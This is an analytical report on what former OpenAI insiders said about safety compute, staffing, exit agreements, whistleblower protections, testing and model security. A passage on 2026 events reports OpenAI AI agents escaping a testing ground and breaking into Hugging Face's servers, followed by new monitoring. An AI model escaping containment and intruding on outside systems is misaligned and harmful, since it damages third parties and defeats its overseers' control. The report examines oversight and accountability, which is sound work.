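# What former OpenAI insiders said in 2024 and 2025 about safety priorities under commercial pressure

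## Who spoke, and what their exit agreements let them say

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This proved very expensive to pursue, so the nonprofit opened a for-profit subsidiary, headed by Sam Altman, to raise the money. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary but, according to Silicon UK, got no direct say in governance. The nonprofit board kept that power. In the spring of 2025, when OpenAI needed two state attorneys general to approve its restructuring, Fortune still said the nonprofit owned and governed the commercial arm.

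Formal control did not end OpenAI's dependence on its investors. Altman said in May 2024 that he was prepared to burn billions every year in pursuit of AGI but had to keep the funding coming. Fortune (2024) wrote that this funding required a constant flow of results ahead of rivals such as Google.

The board tried to use its authority in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" and gave the public no further explanation. The vast majority of employees threatened to quit. Altman was back five days later, and most of the old board left. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, attributes the revolt partly to money, because the employees' equity would be worth millions if OpenAI became a more conventional start-up.

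OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams repeatedly. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI smarter than people. Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. The AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, lasted until October 2024. In the summer of 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counted this as the third safety structure OpenAI had dismantled. OpenAI disputed the count and said it had made a single change of leadership, according to Engadget's *OpenAI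 denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

### The witnesses and their claims

Four former insiders are the main witnesses to how OpenAI treated safety work in these years.

| Witness | Role | Time at OpenAI | Form of statement | What the role allowed the witness to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher in the governance division | 2022 to April 2024 | Online posts, interviews, the June 2024 letter | Policy work and the views of colleagues in safety |
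| William Saunders | Technical staff, latterly on Superalignment | 2021 to February 2024 | The June 2024 letter, Senate testimony | Daily working conditions on a safety team |
| Helen Toner | Member of the nonprofit board | 2021 to November 2023 | Interviews, Senate testimony | What management told the directors |
| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher, then senior adviser for AGI Readiness | 2018 to October 2024 | Departure post | How senior people received policy advice |

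Toner was a director and never an employee, so she can speak with authority about what reached the board but only second-hand about what happened inside a research team. She said in a podcast that Altman gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes", and so the directors could not know how well those processes were working (quoted in Verma and Tiku, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*). Brundage had observed the company the longest of the four, but from a policy role. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes his team's task as thinking about policies to help the company and society at large.

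Former insiders' complaints about safety work can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse. The first is that safety work got **less than promised**. Showing this requires a definite promise, such as OpenAI's public pledge of computing power for superalignment, and a record of what the researchers received. The second is that it got **less than needed**, which is a professional judgement that the company can reject without disputing any facts. The third is that it got **less than commercial work**. Showing this requires comparing budgets or decisions, which few employees are in a position to do.

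Leike's posts on leaving moved quickly from one complaint to another. He wrote that "much more of our bandwidth" should go to preparing for the next generations of models, meaning that safety got less than it needed. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", meaning that it got less priority than commercial work. Either complaint could be true without the other. A company could also keep all its safety promises and still spend too little on safety, if the promises were small.

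### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's property, after a set time. But new employees accepted terms under which they would lose vested units unless they signed a release of claims within sixty days of leaving. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, so new employees had little reason to look closely at this condition.

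The agreement that employees received on leaving went much further. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article for the news site Vox, Piper (2024) revealed that it barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. An outsider who heard no complaint from a former safety researcher therefore could not know whether that person had none or was barred from voicing one.

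OpenAI put pressure in stages on departing employees who hesitated to sign. Piper's follow-up article, which *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes at length, described two cases in which the papers expired after seven days, leaving very little time to find a lawyer when millions of dollars may be at stake. OpenAI told one departing employee that not signing "could impact your equity", as Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024) noted. After another turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice, the company stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him that it could prevent him from selling it.

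That threat is nearly as strong for holders of shares in a private company. OpenAI's units were not listed on a stock exchange. Staff sold them at tender events. The company organised these events and chose who could take part. A former employee whom it shut out would keep the equity but be unable to sell it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He believed he was giving up units that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and he later wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, but he took on no new ones.

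Altman responded on 18 May, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He also wrote that the provision should never have been in the exit papers, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published incorporation documents for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023 and with Altman's signature. Piper read several passages as giving the company near-arbitrary authority to claw equity back or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed separation agreements with the restrictive language. He apologised to staff for the wording, which had been standard since 2019, and said his team had caught the problem about a month earlier.

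Altman could have signed a long corporate document without reading every clause, so the papers do not disprove his claim of ignorance. They do make it harder to believe, because the clawback power appeared in several places. OpenAI's assurance that it never clawed anything back does not settle much, since a threat can work without being carried out, and most departing employees signed.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past staff; OpenAI kept nondisparagement clauses that bound both sides. The promise about equity included Kokotajlo, who had not signed, so by OpenAI's own commitment he kept his units. Accounts in which he forfeited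 them describe what he expected in April, before the company gave way.

The undertaking did not say who could take part in tender events. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Equity of this kind can worry people for years. In July 2026 a former researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI holding was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it.

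Some former staff had never felt barred from speaking. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a web page where they described what they had signed, one recalls assuming that OpenAI could not possibly sue over a true and reasonable statement. This person had not considered that the company could take equity back.

After May 2024, the main restraint on former employees was confidentiality. Most could now give their opinion of OpenAI, but they could not publish its internal figures. They could freely say that safety needed more resources, but they would need those figures to show that a team got less than its promised share, or less than the product teams got.

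### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Six signed anonymously, all of them from OpenAI, and four of those six still worked there. Everyone from OpenAI who gave a name, including Saunders, had already left. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

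The signatories argue that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special forms of corporate governance are not enough to change this. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the obvious example, having failed to remove Altman seven months earlier. The signatories say the companies know much more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, but have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. The signatories add that ordinary whistleblower law is not enough, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question are not yet regulated.

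From this they drew four requests:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The wording goes beyond what OpenAI had conceded in May, since exclusion from a tender event would hinder a benefit as surely as cancellation would.
2. Current and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. A hotline into the company would supply only part of this.
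3. Companies should support open criticism, including criticism in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accept that staff should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists. Until then they want employees to remain free to go to the public.

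The last request is the most demanding because a company would have to tolerate some leaks, and the letter does not specify who decides that the other processes have failed.

The signatories do not allege anywhere in their text that OpenAI gave safety too little compute, too few staff or too little time for testing, though readers have sometimes attributed such a charge to them. A U.S. Senate letter to Altman (2024) says the signatories announced that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but their text does not contain those words. Kokotajlo expressed that sentiment in a separate statement to the Washington Post, in which he said he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly" and accused OpenAI and others of having adopted a "move fast and break things" approach.

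Platformer told readers that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed, and that people who sign such letters "fail to connect high-level hand-wringing" to their companies' products and decisions. The only specific complaint it found in Kokotajlo's accompanying interview with the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first but later reversed its denial, as the Senate letter recounts. That the one concrete allegation held up is some reason not to dismiss the vaguer ones.

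Platformer also gave the obvious reply on the signatories' behalf, that their agreements forbade them to say more. I think this explains less than it seems to

Leike had complained publicly three weeks earlier about how little of OpenAI's effort went to safety, speaking in general terms and disclosing no secrets. The signatories could have done the same, but four of them still worked at OpenAI, and the former staff had reason for caution. Jacob Hilton, who signed under his own name, credited the company with dropping the nondisparagement terms but warned in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". The letter's omission of resources is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

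OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

### What became of the four requests

On 1 July 2024, some OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which has a rule against impeding people who want to report violations to it. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, had required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and had made employees waive whistleblower rewards created by Congress. Because the complaint concerned the right to talk to the government, it could do little for someone who wanted to warn the public about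 a lawful but dangerous product.

In a letter that same month, five senators asked OpenAI about its protections against retaliation and its channels for raising concerns, including "to whom those channels report". Kwon replied on 31 July that the hotline had existed since March, that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency, and that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement terms for all current and former employees. This was a wider claim than in May, when OpenAI had referred to a "majority". The August letter to Altman asked about weak points in these assurances, including how many hotline reports had reached the board and which document would prevail if the handbook and an employment contract conflicted. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns.

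California went further in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. Under this law, developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, which critics thought would stifle innovation for the sake of a distant danger. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo was disappointed but not surprised when OpenAI opposed that bill.

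SB 53 addresses much of the letter's complaint about ordinary whistleblower law, with two restrictions. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent researchers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would likewise cover dangers to public safety as well as breaches of law.

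The hardest case for these protections came in autumn 2026 and concerned outside researchers. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. The company brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2 October 2026) reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

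The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. The company replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reproduced the statement. OpenAI did not specify the breach.

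The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had been careful to remove sensitive details from what he shared, and he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. They feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

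More detail emerged later in the month. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging service Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with him. The three maintain that they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI.

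An outsider cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what the messages contained, and disappearing messages leave little evidence for either side. The dispute concerns the 2024 letter's exception for trade secrets. If the researchers passed on model designs, even the letter's third request would not clearly have covered them. If they passed on safety concerns with the sensitive parts removed, OpenAI did what the signatories had asked companies not to do. It is doubtful that SB 53 would help in either case, because Greenblatt and METR are not among the recipients it names.

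Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the matter on 29 October. According to their letter, which cited the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him to tell them by 13 November what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

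## Compute and staff for safety research

OpenAI made its one numerical promise about safety resources on 5 July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute means the chips and running time needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI divides it among its teams, so more for one team usually means less for another.

OpenAI explained in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) why the team would need so much compute. The usual way of making a model behave relies on people judging its output, but people will not be able to reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as capable as a human researcher, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To get there, the team would train models on tasks too hard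 for people to grade, using other AI systems to help evaluate the results. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Almost all of this work requires compute, so the team could not have carried out the plan without it.

OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not strictly to the Superalignment team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, was similarly ambiguous three weeks later in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said the 20% would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". OpenAI did say the new work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT and similar models safe, so compute spent on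 those efforts should not count toward the 20%.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike followed a day later. That Friday, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities and had "reached a breaking point". In his only remark about chips, quoted by CNN (2024), he said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made the research increasingly hard to do. In reply, Altman agreed that "we have a lot more to do".

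OpenAI told CNN that it had begun to dissolve the superalignment team "in recent weeks", which would mean it started before either of the team's leaders announced he was leaving. A spokesperson said that moving the team's members to other research groups would help the company reach its superalignment goals.

William Saunders, who had worked on the team until February, described its end to a Senate subcommittee that September. He stated in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that both leaders and many of the most important researchers had quit "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He had experienced that struggle himself, but he left OpenAI before the leaders resigned. Leike's posts support his account of Leike's departure, but Sutskever said publicly that he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. The accusation that OpenAI broke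 its 20% pledge came from anonymous sources, not from Saunders's statement or Leike's posts.

### What the anonymous sources described

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the Superalignment team. They said OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra "flex" compute between budgets. According to them, Superalignment's regular budget never came close to the promised 20%, and the company's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. The forum post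 *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes a similar account that someone on the team gave TechCrunch.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never came back to work, and the sources said he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over its compute. Another source said the shortage existed from the start. If that is right, the board crisis cannot fully explain it, and OpenAI may never have budgeted for its own pledge.

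A New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, supports the earlier date. The blogger Zvi quotes the relevant passages in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

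OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. In the passages that Zvi quotes, it does not deny the 1 to 2% figure. In 2024, OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

Some of the anonymous sources may be the same people, so the two articles don't necessarily provide ten separate witnesses. Most of these sources probably wanted the team to have more chips, but Kahn's sources also feared that talking could lose them their jobs or their vested equity, which the exit agreements then put at risk.

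### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever gave the team a clear way of calculating the 20%. It makes a large difference. Let C be the amount of computing that OpenAI could do in one year with everything it had secured by July 2023. (Even C is a little vague, since "secured" might include chips on order.) The source mentioned three possibilities:

- The team gets 20% of C in every one of the four years, or 0.8C altogether.
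- It gets 5% of C a year, which adds up to 0.2C over the four years.
- It gets 1 or 2% of C in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. At 2% a year, this would leave 14% of C for the last year.

OpenAI's promise covered only compute it had secured "to date", but some press coverage suggested an even bigger one. The South China Morning Post wrote in 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips the company had yet to buy.

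The pledge is therefore a share of a fixed quantity, C, while The New Yorker's 1 to 2% is a share of the company's total compute, which grows whenever OpenAI adds chips. The table converts between the two. The doubling and tripling are illustrative, not estimates of OpenAI's growth.

| Total compute in the year | 20% of C, as a share of the total | 5% of C, as a share of the total | 1 to 2% of the total, as a share of C |
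|---|---|---|---|
| C (no growth) | 20% | 5% | 1 to 2% |
| 2C | 10% | 2.5% | 2 to 4% |
| 3C | 6.7% | 1.7% | 3 to 6% |

If OpenAI owed the team 20% of C every year, the reported share was far too small. Total compute would have had to grow to ten times C for 2% of it to equal 20% of C, and the team existed for less than a year.

Under the 5% reading, the shortfall is less certain. If the total stayed the same or doubled, the team still got less than OpenAI owed. But if the total tripled, a team with 2% of it would have received 6% of C, slightly more than OpenAI owed, while a team with 1% would have received only 3%. To meet the 5% commitment, the total would have had to grow to two and a half times C at a 2% share, or five times C at a 1% share.

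If the pledge allowed OpenAI to provide most of the compute in later years, any of these numbers would be consistent with it, because almost none would be due in the first year. OpenAI could still formally meet the pledge under this reading, since the four years run until July 2027 and other teams could use the compute.

Kahn's sources did use the right denominator, saying that the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. This rules out the first reading but not the second, because a team that received exactly 5% of C would also have been nowhere near 20%. The team's own share may understate what OpenAI delivered, because alignment work by other teams might count towards the pledge. But old chips do less work per hour, so if the four people were counting chips, their estimate is too high.

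The arithmetic shows that OpenAI broke its promise only if the promise is read in the most natural way. Murati's reported answer to Leike, that the commitment was never realistic, is better evidence. If the managers had understood the pledge as 5% a year, or as compute to be delivered mostly at the end, she could have told him that he was getting what they had promised. Her answer instead concedes that he was not. However, this is a report of a private conversation, and it would help to have her own account.

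The refusals suggest that the team got less compute than its researchers thought they needed, whatever the 20% meant. On their own they do not show that it got less than it should have, because every team at an AI company wants more chips. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a different approach to safety, with much more weight on rigorous testing of models under development than on theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. A company that believed in this approach might in good faith give a team like Superalignment very few resources, but OpenAI had still made the pledge.

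### How many safety researchers left

When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, it reassigned the team's members, who numbered about 25. Many safety researchers soon left. A forum post from May 2024 named OpenAI cofounder John Schulman as the apparent new head of the superalignment work, but by late August he had left too.

That month Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. Goldman accurately described the roughly 14 departures, or 47%, as "nearly half". Two months later, *End of an Era*, in the newsletter Obsolete, cited the same report for the claim that "more than half" had left, which would have required at least 16 departures out of 30.

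Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so for the later departures he relied on public announcements and friends still at OpenAI. Much of his count is easy to check, though. Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike, which makes ten departures including those two. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher. It excludes people who worked on the safety of current products.

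OpenAI gave Goldman a statement much like its earlier one about the June letter. It did not dispute the count or give its own figure.

Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from 770 employees during the board crisis to about 1,700 by October 2024, according to Obsolete. If Kokotajlo's numbers are roughly right, AGI safety researchers fell from about 4% of the staff to about 1%. This comparison is rough because the dates do not match exactly. Even if none of the 14 had left, the researchers' share would have fallen by more than half.

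Why they left is less clear. Kokotajlo described the exodus as "people sort of individually giving up", but acknowledged that he could not speak to every resignation. Those who left may have wanted many things besides more resources. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, so a team's research did not always end with the team. Some researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, think the danger from AGI is overhyped and would not see a smaller AGI safety staff as much of a problem.

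### Miles Brundage's departure

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the company was disbanding the team. He wrote in his departure post that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either. By "ready" he meant able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for general benefit.

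Brundage qualified this charge in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find the statement controversial, and that being ready is a different question from being on track to be ready in time. A company can be unprepared today for something it expects in several years and still be preparing at a reasonable pace. Brundage did not say whether OpenAI was on track. He thought that would depend on regulation, the difficulty of the safety problems and the company's culture, and he regarded recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction on culture. But he considered the remaining gaps large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

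He gave three reasons for leaving: he lacked the time and freedom to publish on all the topics he cared about, he wanted to be and appear less biased, and he had done much of what he set out to do. He accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He did not complain about compute or headcount, and said he was "excited to see the team continue to ramp up investment" in its safety culture.

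Others seem to have had problems with publication too. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. According to Fortune (2024), Altman had also attacked Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Some readers concluded that Brundage left because nobody was listening to him. Obsolete quotes a Twitter post that bases this argument on his remark that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps he saw. According to the post, he would surely have new things to say in future, so if he was finished advising them, he must have noticed that his advice had no effect.

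Brundage's remark could mean that OpenAI ignored his advice, but it is weak evidence of that. He divided his work into OpenAI's readiness and the world's readiness. He had given his advice on the first and thought he could do more about the second from outside, which explains the remark even if nobody ignored him. He also told his colleagues that people usually overestimate the cost of raising concerns, which would be an odd thing to write if his own experience had been bad. But he may have been free to speak without being heeded, and he didn't name any recommendation of his that the company had adopted.

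Obsolete raises another possibility, that Brundage softened his criticism to avoid scaring safety-minded people away from OpenAI, but concedes that he may simply have had few complaints. The theory is hard to test because praise and criticism would both confirm it. There are more concrete reasons to expect a diplomatic post. Brundage thanked Altman, Jason Kwon and other OpenAI staff for comments on drafts, and the company had offered his next project funding and early access to models, which he had not yet decided whether to accept. The post is good evidence that publication limits drove him out, but it is no evidence either way about the resources of safety teams.

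### Where the work went

The AGI Readiness team's economic research sub-team moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the remaining staff joined other teams. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, later testified that she had seen no opportunity there to do the work she wanted, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Some projects went to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team, which was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In early 2026 the company disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", a new post in which he studied how AI would change society. After about five months, he announced in July that he was leaving. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026),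 reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had joined to lead a team called Strategic Futures, with a short handover from Achiam.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that month as OpenAI merged safety with research under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second such merger in less than two years. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke, at first as interim head. When OpenAI denied in August that it had disbanded its preparedness team, it said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to her. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, objected that no single team now had the whole picture. Merging safety with research may bring safety staff closer to the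 models they study, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to count.

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

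The monitoring is a real cost, which OpenAI said it would not pass on to customers, but it does not fulfill the 2023 pledge. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, a hypothetical figure, monitoring it would use an extra 2% of the total. The monitoring also covers present models, whereas the pledge was for research on how to control future ones.

OpenAI still plans to build the automated researcher from its 2023 plan, but in a more general form. The original plan was for a researcher devoted to alignment, with the core problem solved by mid-2027. In September 2026 the company said it had met its goal of an AI "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote at the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring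 well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. That figure covers all research, with no separate figure for safety.

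## Testing and security before release

On 17 September 2024, Toner and Saunders testified under oath to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee (*Oversight of AI*, 2024). Both said that release dates tend to determine how much safety work a model gets. Saunders also said that OpenAI had left its most advanced models open to theft by its own staff.

### Toner on launch dates

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner argued that researchers have no agreed scientific method for comparing models' capabilities or assessing their risks, and that the methods for reducing those risks are equally immature. She called current techniques, such as training a chatbot not to say forbidden things, "bandaids" that are unlikely to hold up as the systems get smarter.

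The companies need billions of dollars for data centres and compete for researchers who want to work wherever the most advanced work is happening. This gives them a strong reason to release quickly, and they have no clear standard for when to wait. Toner wrote that in "some companies" launch dates end up determining "how much safety work can be crammed in beforehand".

Even careful staff who want a safe product will stop testing on launch day if nobody can say what result would justify a delay. The argument explains why a company might behave this way but does not show that any particular company did. Toner did not name OpenAI at this point, but in the next paragraph she wrote that her time on its board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

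Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked what she had in mind. She gave two examples, Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India and the launch of GPT-4o (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). She drew on public reporting for both, and she had left the board before GPT-4o launched.

Senator Josh Hawley read Altman's earlier assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested extensively, and brought in outside experts, before releasing any new system. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but "the question is how much is enough", and who decides. She said a safety team might help design a product from the start or might receive it two weeks before the deadline, though she was not referring to any specific incident at OpenAI. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed, and that she had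 serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right.

### Saunders on testing and theft

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous abilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders said the company often told customers it would ship by a certain date, and only then worked out how much safety work it could do, "subject to office politics". He did not say which models this had affected.

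Saunders also said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back. If hundreds of people could take the file, a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit or hack only one of them. Saunders did not allege that anyone had stolen a model. He told Blumenthal that OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow researchers down.

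Saunders could observe the access controls and the deadlines himself, but he could not say from experience whether the company fixed either problem after he left. His other warnings were forecasts. He said that OpenAI might miss dangerous abilities in future models and would not be ready in time. He also saw at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, though he thought it would probably take longer.

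Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published this finding itself when it announced the model a few days earlier. In that case, at least, its tests had caught the ability he feared they would miss.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo the previous year calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign states. He shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership, and later with board members after what he described as a major security incident. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing it with the board.

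OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking. He said the leak in question was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line in it about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo, though his account is the only public evidence of this. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure and disputed his description of its security. He acknowledged sending a document to outsiders, so the dispute is about how sensitive it was and how much the memo counted against him.

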